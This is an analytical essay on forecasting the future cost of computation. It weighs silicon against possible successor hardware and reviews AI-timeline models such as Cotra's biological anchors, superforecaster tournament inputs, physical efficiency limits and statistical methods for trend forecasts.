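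Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more. Of the 128 forecasts about technology, 47 (37%) were correct. Across all subjects, forecasts based on quantitative trends were right 48% of the time and those based on expert opinion 16%, although all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report. Wrong forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so there is no general reason to add years to every prediction.

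*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest score, an average accuracy of 0.76 across 81 forecasts for 2020. The average was 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for physical ones. The paper used a more generous scoring rule, which counted a forecast as correct if the system existed anywhere by 2020, even as a tested prototype, and allowed partial credit.

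By that rule, a prediction that optical processors would exist by 2026 would count as a success because companies already sell them, whether or not they made computing any cheaper. A cost forecast has to get the size of the gain right as well as the date, and none of these studies tested that. Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that arrived without a forecast, so a surprise like the use of GPUs for neural networks would not have affected the score.

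Extending a trend has its own risks. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu gave the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions a score of 7% and attributed this partly to the assumption that exponential progress must continue.

### The hardware lottery

Splitting Infinity argues that unconventional computing is probably a poor bet because so many people have tried it and none has overtaken semiconductors. Success would be worth a fortune, "a trillion dollar bill that nobody has picked up". The argument has some force, but how much depends on why the attempts failed.

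Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but could not get parts made precisely enough, and engineers took another century to rediscover its main ideas. Hardware also delayed neural networks for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. The networks' poor results in those years were therefore weak evidence of what they could do on other machines.

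Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% belief that a technology can work economically. If it can, each decade of effort has a 50% chance of proving it. After four failed decades, the belief should fall to 1.5%. But if missing factories or software reduced the chance to 20% per decade, the belief should fall only to 9%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that failure is weaker evidence against a technology when other obstacles made success unlikely.

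The history of neural networks is less encouraging for new hardware than for neglected algorithms. Engineers built special machines for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, including an analog chip in 1991. They did not last, because custom silicon was expensive and had too few buyers. Hooker also points out that steadily improving general-purpose processors could quickly erase a special machine's lead. Neural networks finally succeeded on the GPU, a mass-produced chip that gamers had already paid for. Today's analog and optical processors are more like the special machines than like the GPU, although AI now gives them a far larger market than any neural network chip had in 1991.

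The hardware lottery may be putting some algorithms at a disadvantage now. Hooker describes capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could similarly hold back text diffusion, which generates text by gradually removing noise. The same could be true of models suited to p-bits. Hooker acknowledges how hard it is to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and many ideas are unpopular because they work badly.

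Whatever the outcome of the lottery, no new customer or software can reduce the energy that even an ideal refrigerator needs to keep a chip at 4 kelvin. Contamination in nanotubes, by contrast, is a manufacturing problem that engineers have already reduced. A second market could also help, as games did for GPUs. Optical components have one in data links, and superconducting inductors may find one in the control chips of quantum computers. Neither market existed on a useful scale for most of the decades in which earlier attempts failed.

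## How AI forecasts have treated hardware beyond silicon

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her report became the best-known attempt to use the price of computation to forecast when advanced AI will arrive. Cotra expected hardware beyond silicon to matter eventually, but her model has no term for it.

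### Cotra's model and its price path

Cotra asked when an AI developer could afford to train a transformative model. She compared the computation such a model would need with the amount a developer could buy, according to Epoch AI's summary of her report.

Cotra used six "biological anchors" to estimate how much computing it would take to train transformative AI. The lowest, about 10^28 FLOP, is the computing a human brain does from birth to age 32. The highest, about 10^41 FLOP, is the computing done by all nervous systems over evolutionary history. Three anchors, with a combined weight of 65%, are based on the brain's processing power and the amount of data that neural networks of different sizes need. They give estimates of 10^32 to 10^37 FLOP. Cotra assigned a 10% probability to every anchor being too low.

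What a developer can buy is a product of three factors:

effective computation = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on one training run × gain from better algorithms

For the first factor, Cotra assumed 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025, a halving time of 2.5 years and a cap of 10^24. After t years, a dollar therefore buys

4 × 10^17 × 2^(t/2.5) FLOP, up to 10^24

The cap on FLOP per dollar is 2.5 million times the starting value. Reaching it takes 21.3 halvings of the price, or about 53 years, so the model reaches it around 2078. In 2050 a dollar buys 4 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/2,400 of the cap, so the cap has little effect on the model's 46% probability of affordable TAI by that year.

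Cotra's estimate of how quickly the price of computation would halve was a compromise. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) quotes her reasons at length. Prices had halved about every 3.5 years between 2008 and 2018, and she thought that recent trend was probably more informative than older data. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and had survived more than one change of hardware, and Nvidia's new A100 chip suggested a halving time of 2 to 2.5 years. She also expected a one-time gain of about sixfold from specialising chips for deep learning, with a factor of three from moving memory closer to the arithmetic and a factor of two from 8-bit precision.

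Cotra set the cap by adding up the improvements she could foresee for silicon, which totaled about six orders of magnitude. She wrote that she "would bet that effective FLOP per dollar will eventually move past the plateau", perhaps by several orders of magnitude. Optical computing was her leading candidate because companies were already working on it. She considered three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing more distant.

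Raising the cap to reflect that bet would change nothing before 2078. If an optical machine made computing much cheaper in 2045, the model could represent the drop only with a shorter halving time, which would also lower prices in every earlier year.

Cotra said her price forecast was most solid until about 2040 and "likely incorrect" after that. She considered it the estimate in her report most likely to be mistaken in ways she could have discovered, because she had neither interviewed hardware experts nor read the industry's own forecasts. Most of the forecast covers the years after 2040. Prices fall 64-fold in the first 15 years and another 39,000-fold in the next 38.

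### The tournament's slower path

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests). About 30 superforecasters predicted the lowest price of a given computing speed in 2024, 2030 and 2050. Their median answers for 2024 and 2050 imply that the price would halve every 4.1 years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, and Hadshar.

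| Price path from 2025 | Halving time | Gain by 2040 | Gain by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2.5 years | 64× | 1,024× |
| Tournament, fastest (90% range) | 2.6 years | 55× | 780× |
| Tournament, median | 4.1 years | 13× | 69× |
| Tournament, slowest (90% range) | 7.5 years | 4× | 10× |

The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar trace the long-run difference between Cotra's forecast and the tournament's mostly to views on technologies such as optical computing. One tournament team called optical neural networks promising, and another cited Cotra's list and thought a breakthrough could bring back a halving time of one to two years. But the teams gave these possibilities less weight than Cotra did, and set them against physical limits, a possible war over Taiwan, scarce materials and weaker demand for efficient chips.

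Optics may explain less of the gap in 2050 than this suggests. Cotra's forecast gain by then is 15 times the tournament's median, but it includes the sixfold gain from specialised chips, which the tournament's question excluded. If all of that sixfold gain came after 2025, exotic hardware and everything else would account for only the remaining factor of 2.5.

The inferred halving time also depends on a faulty starting point. Many participants took current prices from an outdated Wikipedia table, and some predicted future prices higher than those already available. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that the best processors gave about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, six times the tournament's median for 2024. Correcting the starting point would lengthen the halving time to about 7 years if participants chose a price for 2050 directly, but would leave it at 4.1 years if they extended a rate of progress.

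### Separating hardware from spending

With the tournament's medians as inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date for TAI of about 2090 instead of 2050. The price of computation and the amount a developer will spend on one training run account for most of the delay.

Cotra assumed spending of $1 billion in 2025, doubling every 2.5 years until it reached 1% of the largest national economy. The tournament's medians imply $35 million, doubling every 8.4 years. For 2050, these assumptions give:

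| In 2050 | Cotra | Tournament | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4.1 × 10^20 | 4.8 × 10^19 | 8.5 |
| Spending on the largest run | About $500 billion | About $275 million | 1,800 |
| Computation bought | 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP | 15,000 |

A rough way to separate the two effects is to ask when each combination of inputs would buy the 2 × 10^32 FLOP that Cotra's inputs buy in 2050:

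| Price path | Spending path | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Cotra | 2050 |
| Tournament | Cotra | 2061 |
| Cotra | Tournament | 2071 |
| Tournament | Tournament | 2088 |

Slower hardware progress alone delays the forecast date by 11 years, and slower spending alone delays it by 21. Together they delay it by 38 years, because each shortfall takes longer to make up when the other is also present. The calculation leaves out algorithms, where the tournament was more optimistic than Cotra, but its final date is close to the published 2090. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar also name spending as the biggest factor.

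Both sets of inputs use Cotra's estimate of the computation needed, whose anchors span 13 orders of magnitude. Their prices differ by less than one order of magnitude by 2050. The superforecasters' inputs imply a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, but when asked directly they put it at 3.75%, so the results don't represent what they believed about AI.

### The trend that outlived its machines

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave the classic argument for expecting a successor to silicon. In a piece published by the website Edge, he called the shrinking of transistors on chips the fifth paradigm of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, transistors replaced them and computing kept getting cheaper. On this view, a new paradigm will continue this trend once transistors can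 shrink no further.

Cotra relied on a weaker version of the argument when she gave some weight to the older, faster trend. In 2023, the blog post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* presented a much stronger version. It fitted a curve to Kurzweil's chart, which starts in 1900, and found that the doubling time had been shrinking, reaching 0.93 years by 2023. The post projected a gain of about 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with tenfold for an ordinary exponential trend.

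The thousandfold projection is fragile because a doubling time of 0.93 years, held for seven years, gives a gain of only about 185-fold. Much of the projected gain therefore depends on further acceleration and on reading the chart by eye, which the author acknowledged. The curve also implies more than a ninefold gain from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, while the computing performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips rose about 3.3-fold. A former chip designer commented that progress in price-performance had slowed, with successive hundredfold gains taking 6, 9 and 11 years.

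The long record is also less smooth than Kurzweil's chart suggests. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* cites an analysis in which progress slowed in the 1970s and 1980s and then sped up again. By 2017, according to AI Impacts, the lowest prices were falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every 4 years over the previous quarter-century. The slower rate is equivalent to prices halving every 3 to 4.8 years, a range that includes the tournament's median. A forecaster in 2017 could have read these figures as the end of the trend or as another temporary slowdown. Recent gains in AI chips favour the second reading.

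A deeper problem is deciding what counts as a new paradigm. The basic switch in computers has changed four times, and all four changes had begun by the 1960s. If only a new switch counts, the trend has continued for about sixty years without a new paradigm. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth* treats the GPU as a paradigm, although it is a silicon chip with a different layout. If redesigns like that count, the trend could continue for a long time on silicon, and its history would be no particular reason to expect optical or reversible machines.

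The post's author replied to critics that economies of scale and better manufacturing can lower prices without any improvement in the hardware itself. This is a fair point, and it matters more to a cost forecast than switching speed does. A commenter added that Nvidia's profit margins, reportedly 80 to 90% of the sale price, could shrink too. But even eliminating a 90% margin would be a one-time change that cut the price tenfold at most.

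### The case that no successor is ready

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the chance of a new computing technology at global scale by 2043 at about 0.3%. Sanders had studied possible replacements for the transistor for his doctorate. They multiplied three estimates:

1. a 20% chance that by about 2035 someone invents a device that factories can mass-produce and that beats the transistor on both cost and energy per operation
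2. a 5% chance that such a device is more than ten times better
3. a 30% chance that industry can then scale it up within 5 to 15 years

Some forecasters compare technological development to climbing a ladder. Sales of silicon chips at each rung paid for the climb to the next. They argue that a new technology has to start far below silicon's present level, where nobody will buy its slow, expensive early products, so investors must fund the whole climb. It must also win a price war against chipmakers that have high margins and have already paid for their factories.

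Even changes within silicon technology have been slow. The six major ones that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list took an average of 25 years to go from first prototype to mass production, ranging from 12 years for strained silicon to about 40 for hafnium oxide insulators. Anything that replaces silicon by 2043 should therefore already exist in a laboratory, and they judged that no candidate was close.

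For silicon itself they expected a further 10- to 100-fold gain in computing per dollar over 15 years. Their starting point was the step from the A100 to the H100, which increased speed 3.2-fold. About 1.5-fold came from denser transistors, 1.4-fold from a faster clock and 1.5-fold from getting more operations out of each transistor. They expected the first two sources to fade and had most hope for the third. The resulting odds for computing costs by 2043 were:

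| Gain over the H100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| About 10× | 50% |
| About 100× | 40% |
| About 1,000× | 6% |
| 10,000× or more | 2% |

The table gives an 8% chance of at least a thousandfold gain, more than 25 times the chance the forecast gives a successor to silicon. By these estimates, if computing does become a thousand times cheaper by 2043, silicon will probably be the reason.

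Kurzweil's side has a good answer to the second estimate. A machine needs to be ten times better than the transistor to displace it everywhere, but a smaller advantage in AI work alone could lower the price of AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves think a newcomer is most likely to succeed as a specialised machine-learning chip. The record of slow development also leaves some room for hope, because work on several candidates began long ago. The first nanotube computer ran in 2013, so a development time of 12 to 40 years from then would put mass production between 2025 and 2053.

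The sceptics can reply that this reading is too generous. All six items on the list succeeded, so the list leaves out the many prototypes that never reached a factory. The six were also improvements to silicon that customers were waiting for, and a replacement for silicon should take longer.

The two camps disagree little about the next 15 years. A gain of 10 to 100 times over that period means a halving time of 2.3 to 4.5 years, a range that includes both Cotra's 2.5 years and the tournament's 4.1. Silicon's record is similar. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found a doubling time of 2.95 years for the top GPUs at any given time, which is within the range, and 2.07 years for GPUs common in machine learning, which is slightly faster. The camps disagree about exotic hardware mainly for the 2040s and later, a period for which Cotra trusted her forecast least and about which Allyn-Feuer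 and Sanders say they are open-minded.

### Forethought's physical ceilings

Physical limits offer another way to forecast hardware gains beyond 2040. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an institute that studies advanced AI, estimates how much more efficient chips could become. For CMOS chips, it adopts the roughly 200-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues calculated.

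For the Landauer limit, the note reasons as follows:

1. At the limit, one joule pays for about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures.
2. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it loses at least 8. Intermediate steps raise this to about 10.
3. One joule could therefore pay for about 3 × 10^19 operations.
4. Chips today manage about 10^13, which leaves some 6.5 orders of magnitude.

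Reversible computing could go further.

The second step is optimistic for ordinary logic. By the usual scaling, a simple 8-bit multiplier has about 1,200 transistors, or 300 gates of four transistors each, and most kinds of gate discard information. If each gate erases one bit, an operation requires 300 erasures instead of 10, and the room for improvement shrinks to five orders of magnitude. Reliable switching removes another one or two, as Ho and colleagues assumed, which leaves three or four. To get close to Forethought's figure, a chip would need partly reversible logic to avoid most of the erasures inside its multipliers.

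Even a forecaster who knew the right ceiling could not work out from it alone when chips would reach it. At 34% a year, the recent rate for AI supercomputers, a gain of two orders of magnitude would take 16 years and a gain of six would take 47. At 10% a year, they would take 48 and 145 years. Progress could also stop far below the ceiling if nobody finds a device worth manufacturing.

An energy ceiling does not give a price either. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^7 joules, which converts each ceiling into the most computation a dollar could buy if the hardware were free:

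| Level of efficiency | FLOP per joule | FLOP per dollar with free hardware |
|---|---|---|
| CMOS ceiling of Ho and colleagues, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| The same, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| Needed for Cotra's cap | 2.8 × 10^16 | 10^24 |
| Forethought's Landauer estimate, 8-bit | 3 × 10^19 | 1.1 × 10^27 |

With electricity at a tenth of the total cost, even a millionfold gain in energy efficiency would cut that cost by a factor of only 1.11, because the hardware must still be paid for. Forethought's measure is suited to estimating how much computing a given supply of power could support, and Forethought does not try to forecast prices.

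The table also shows a problem with Cotra's cap, which was meant to describe silicon. Even if hardware were free, the cap would be 6 times the central CMOS ceiling at 4 bits and about 100 times the ceiling at 16 bits. Her price path would cross the 16-bit ceiling in about 2062, after which it would require lower precision, cheaper electricity or a machine that is not ordinary CMOS. Ho and colleagues' estimate is uncertain enough that the 4-bit gap could disappear, but the later part of her silicon forecast may depend on the exotic hardware she meant to leave out.

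Another estimate of the ceiling seems to contain an error. Epoch AI predicted that GPUs would plateau at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, and converted this to 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar over three years of use. But 10^22 to 10^23 is the total number of operations one processor would perform in three years at those speeds. At $1,000 per processor, the plateau would be 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP per dollar, which Cotra's path reaches between 2037 and 2045.

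### Could AI shorten hardware development?

Forethought describes a "chip technology feedback loop", in which AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC and the equipment maker ASML. Better chips then allow better AI, which designs still better chips. If the loop works, the 25-year average of past changes would be a poor guide to future ones.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted in 2023 that AI would help this much. They argued that early AI researchers would face "the same exact difficulties" as human ones, above all the physical limits on the energy a transistor needs. They also pointed out that a chip takes months to manufacture, however quickly it is designed.

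AI has become much better at research since then. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. By then AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds, were making progress on those that take hours, and were close to handling ones that take a day. But developing a new device also requires wafers, measurements and months of reliability tests.

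Amdahl's law gives a sense of the effect. Suppose 60% of a 25-year development is thinking, design and analysis, and the other 40% is fabrication and testing:

| Effect of AI | Development time |
|---|---|
| None | 25 years |
| Thinking ten times faster | 11.5 years |
| Thinking takes no time | 10 years |
| Thinking ten times faster, half as much fabrication and testing | 6.5 years |

The shares are invented, but they show where the most time can still be saved. Once AI has sped up the thinking, it helps most by making factory runs unnecessary, for example with simulations that engineers trust enough to skip a test chip. The history of beyond-CMOS devices is discouraging, because better simulations repeatedly changed which device looked best. AI could also run many experiments in parallel, if someone pays for the equipment.

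The benefit of AI would differ between technologies. AI can develop and test new algorithms for p-bit machines and quantum computers largely in software, as Extropic has begun to do, but making cleaner and more uniform nanotubes takes laboratory work.

AI would speed up work on silicon too, and those gains would probably come sooner, because existing factories can already make an improved GPU. Research done by AI could therefore make computing much cheaper without helping the alternatives to silicon catch up. It would also affect timeline forecasts less than it might seem, because an AI that can run a hardware programme may already be close to transformative. Most of the cheaper hardware would then arrive after the date Cotra was trying to predict.

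### How the forecasts have scored so far

Cotra's starting estimate of computing per dollar was the first of her inputs that anyone could check. In 2022 she raised it from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. The A100 gave two to three times as much computing per dollar as the chip she had used, large buyers paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were using about half of their chips' peak speed instead of a third.

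At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 5 × 10^18 16-bit operations at half of peak speed, not counting servers, buildings or electricity. The 2022 figure was close to this, and the 2020 figure was about 13 times too low. Much of the error in the 2020 figure came from misjudging the prices buyers were already paying that year, rather than the pace of technology. The tournament's median for 2024 was about a seventh of the 2025 value, and even its most optimistic figure was too low.

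Since 2023, price-performance has grown 49% a year, compared with 32% on Cotra's path and 18% on the tournament's. If the recent rate continued, by about the end of 2031 a dollar would buy as much computing as the tournament expected for 2050. Three years of data cannot settle a 25-year forecast, but the tournament's price path will come true only if growth slows severely.

Spending has also grown roughly as Cotra expected. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar noted that the tournament's forecast of $35 million for the largest training run of 2024 was already too low in 2023.

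The large error in the forecasts was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who checked Cotra's inputs and those of a later model by Tom Davidson against Epoch AI's data. The forecasts put algorithmic improvement at 30% a year, but the measured rate was about 200%. Overall, effective computation for training grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with a forecast of 3.6-fold.

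That gap is a factor of 3 a year. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3, and longer training runs, cheaper chips and higher spending together account for the other 1.3. Over five years, the error from algorithms compounds to about 65-fold. If price-performance grew 49% a year instead of 32%, the difference would compound to 1.8-fold over the same period.

Cotra said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. Her estimate relied mostly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like image classification.

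When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030 for AI at a broadly human level. If that is right, such AI will arrive while silicon is still improving, and the choice between a 2.5-year and a 4.1-year halving time hardly affects the date. The blogger Nostalgebraist had objected that Cotra's conclusion was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Astral Codex Ten argues that this assumption did not matter much, but that Nostalgebraist was right to suspect that the result depended on one or two rough guesses. Hardware beyond silicon matters more if transformative AI needs far more computation than a developer can buy in the 2030s. It also matters for forecasting the cost of running AI in 2050.

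Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher quoted in the review, pointed out that Cotra entered the halving time as a single fixed number when it should have been a range of possibilities that changes over time. This fault directly affects those longer forecasts. Her spreadsheet has no place to enter, for example, a 10% chance of a much cheaper machine in 2045. Shortening the halving time slightly would instead represent a small, certain speedup that starts in 2025.

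## Projecting cost per operation when a successor is uncertain

A forecaster can project cost per operation without deciding whether silicon will get a successor. They can forecast the cost for silicon alone, with a margin of error, and then add a probability that a new machine arrives and a range of gains it might bring.

### How far to trust a trend

The simplest forecast extends the past rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such a forecast should be. In their model, the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, y, changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock:

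y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

This model is a random walk with drift. The drift is the steady amount μ, and K, the standard deviation of the shocks n_t, measures how volatile progress is. Shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the forecast continues from the higher cost and does not return to the old trend line.

The error has two sources. Independent shocks over τ years add up to a variance of K²τ. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from only m yearly changes, so the estimate is typically off by K/√m a year, or τ times that after τ years. Adding the two variances gives

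expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The second term is larger whenever the horizon is longer than the record, so data on recent AI chips alone can't support a forecast for 2050. By Epoch AI's figures, price-performance improved by 23% between chips bought in 2023 and those bought in 2024, and by 91% between 2024 and 2025. These two changes give a K of about 0.31. With m = 2, the typical error after 25 years is a factor of about 300.

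Farmer and Lafond tested their model on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and beer. They made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each using six years of costs and looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Years of unusually fast or slow improvement tend to be followed by similar years, so they added a correlation between neighbouring years and chose its strength to match the errors.

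The cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year over the 38 years in their data, with K = 0.24. For a technology with that record, the typical error (one standard deviation) grows like this:

| Years ahead | Independent shocks | Correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | factor of 1.8 | factor of 2.1 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| 25 | 4.7 | 8.3 |

These figures may still be optimistic. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity. Someone forecasting at the time could not have known which to drop. Even for the remaining 53, forecasts more than about 11 years ahead tended to overestimate progress.

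Another common method, Wright's law, relates cost to cumulative production instead of time. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested it on 51 products and found that it did about as well as a time trend, because production usually grows exponentially. The two methods give different forecasts when production growth changes. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, while price-performance grows 49%. If the ratio of their logarithmic growth rates stayed the same and sales growth fell to 20% a year, price-performance would grow only 8% a year.

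### When the technology itself changes

A random walk does not fit the sudden arrival of a successor. With the transistor's volatility, a tenfold fall in cost within one year would be a shock of about 7.5 standard deviations, which is practically impossible under the model. A slow replacement fits better, since the model gives about a 2% chance that costs will be a tenth of the trend or less after ten years.

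The historical data include some changes of technology. New methods of DNA sequencing replaced the old one partway through the record, and the K for sequencing is 0.83, more than three times the transistor's. Farmer and Lafond did not model such breaks separately, but the breaks contribute to the measured errors. A forecaster can't tell from those errors how likely a particular break is, such as a change from silicon to optics.

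Their method can also compare two competing technologies if both have a cost record. In their example, solar panels whose cost falls about 10% a year compete with a technology that costs a third as much and does not improve. Solar has an even chance of being cheaper after about 11 years. None of the machines that might replace silicon has a comparable record of cost per operation. Because forecasts of this kind need such a record, Way, Ives and colleagues (2021) restricted theirs in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* to technologies with enough commercial history.

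Way and colleagues also warn about price floors. They collected 2,905 model projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell 15% a year. Many such models assumed a minimum cost, and real costs repeatedly fell below it. Ho and colleagues' CMOS ceiling has a better basis in physics than those floors did, but a forecaster should still hesitate to assume that silicon's price trend will stop at a fixed date.

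### A mixture worked by hand

Suppose, for illustration, that silicon alone gives 100 times as many operations per dollar in 2050 as in 2025, an average gain of 20% a year, well below the recent 49%. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that a successor is in volume use by 2050, and that it would then multiply silicon's gain by 3, 10 or 100, with probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15%.

| Outcome in 2050 | Probability | Gain in operations per dollar | Contribution to the mean |
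|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon only | 80% | 100× | 80 |
| Successor, 3 times better | 10% | 300× | 30 |
| Successor, 10 times better | 7% | 1,000× | 70 |
| Successor, 100 times better | 3% | 10,000× | 300 |

The median is 100, the same as if no successor were possible. The mean is 480, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from an outcome with a 3% probability. The 95th percentile is 1,000. Three forecasters with identical beliefs could appear to disagree if each reported a different one of these figures as "the forecast".

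Some readers will find the assumed odds generous. The mixture gives a 10% chance of a successor at least ten times better, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance at about 0.3% by 2043. The multipliers also apply to total cost, not just energy.

### Which figure for which decision

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the best single forecast depends on how bad each kind of error is. The mean minimises the average squared error, and the median minimises the average absolute error. If guessing too low is 19 times as bad as guessing too high by the same amount, the best forecast is the 95th percentile.

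In Gneiting's simulation, a statistician who knew the process behind a volatile asset price forecast its mean each day. A pessimist who gave the same very low number every day scored slightly better on absolute error, because forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error. A comparison of computing forecasts could misrank forecasters in the same way if nobody told them which figure to report, such as the mean or the median.

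For the price of computing, the choice might work like this:

- A planner who wants the single figure with an even chance of being too high or too low should use the median, 100.
- A laboratory with a fixed budget, which values every extra operation equally, should use the mean, 480.
- A weather service that must run the same simulation every day should average the cost instead. The expected cost is 0.84% of today's, a 119-fold improvement.
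- A security agency that wants to know how much computing a hostile group might be able to afford should look at the 95th percentile, 1,000, and probably beyond it.

The laboratory and the weather service get very different answers from the same beliefs. A successor that makes computing 10,000 times cheaper greatly raises the laboratory's average number of operations, but it can save the weather service at most the remaining 1% of today's bill.

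### Silicon's own uncertainty

So far the mixture treats silicon's 100-fold gain as certain and only the successor as uncertain. Farmer and Lafond's results give a more realistic spread for silicon. They found that technologies that improve faster are usually more volatile. Their fitted relationship gives a volatility, K, of about 0.16 for a trend of 20% a year. If the record is as long as the transistor's, the typical error after 25 years is then a factor of 4. With the transistor's volatility instead, it is a factor of 8.3.

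| Typical error for silicon | Silicon only, 5th to 95th percentile | With a possible successor | Median with a possible successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100–1,000 | 100 |
| Factor of 4 | 10–1,000 | 11–3,100 | 130 |
| Factor of 8.3 | 3–3,200 | 4–7,800 | 140 |

With an error of a factor of 4, silicon alone has a 95th percentile of 1,000, the same as the original mixture. A forecaster who focuses only on exotic machines could therefore miss an equally large uncertainty in ordinary chips. The upper end for silicon is probably too high, because a random walk does not include physical limits. This problem does not affect the lower end, which the successor hardly changes.

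### From first product to volume use

The 20% refers to volume use, and a first product can come much earlier. Changes of generation within silicon are fast. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's Blackwell chips took 20% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024 and 60% two quarters later. Customers could buy the new chips from the same company as before and run most of their existing software.

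New requirements slow adoption even inside the chip industry. Lithography tools that used 248-nanometre light took 11 years to outsell their predecessors, partly because the light-sensitive coatings they needed were not ready. A machine that needs new factories and software could easily take longer.

A successor to silicon may start out more expensive. Suppose its first product costs ten times as much per operation as silicon, but its operations per dollar grow 40% a year while silicon's grow 20%. The successor would match silicon's cost per operation after about 15 years. If silicon's operations per dollar keep growing 49% a year instead, the successor would never catch up.

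Suppose a forecaster's 20% was really the chance of a first product by 2050, spread evenly at about 0.9% a year. If volume use comes ten years after the first product, only a product launched by 2040 would reach it by 2050, and the chance of volume use by then falls to 12.5%. The mean gain in operations per dollar falls from 480 to about 340.

Growth is hard to forecast even for an established technology like solar, which has decades of sales behind it. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) gives a 90% range of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours for the solar energy supplied in 2050, so the top of the range is 16 times the bottom.

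"Volume use" also needs a definition. Google's TPU v6e, one of the most cost-effective chips in Epoch AI's data, made up under 3% of spending in the last quarter of 2025. If a successor that delivered ten times as much computing per dollar as silicon took 10% of spending, the average dollar would buy only 1.9 times as much computing, though buyers who could use the new machine would get the full tenfold gain.

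### If silicon slows down

The successor's chances probably depend on silicon's progress, although the table of ranges treats the two as independent. When silicon improves slowly, investors have more reason to fund alternatives, and those alternatives have more time to catch up. IBM ended its Josephson programme largely because silicon was improving so fast, and the NSA's experts proposed superconducting computers in 2005, after clock speeds had stalled.

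Suppose silicon has an even chance of gaining 30-fold or 300-fold by 2050, and keep the successor's overall chance at 20%:

| Successor's chance if silicon is slow / fast | Mean gain | Chance of only a 30-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% / 10% | 540× | 35% |
| 20% / 20% | 790× | 40% |
| 10% / 30% | 1,050× | 45% |

In the first row, the successor partly offsets slow silicon, and treating the two as independent would overstate the mean by almost half. The last row is also possible, because a war over Taiwan or a collapse in AI investment could slow silicon and cut funding for its competitors at the same time, while AI that speeds up research could help both.

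### Changing one input at a time

These variations start from the original mixture, with no spread in silicon's gain:

| Change | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 480 | 1,000 |
| Silicon gains 30× | 30 | 140 | 300 |
| Silicon gains 300× | 300 | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Successor has a 4% chance | 100 | 180 | 100 |
| Successor has a 40% chance | 100 | 860 | 10,000 |
| Successor comes ten years after its first product | 100 | 340 | 1,000 |
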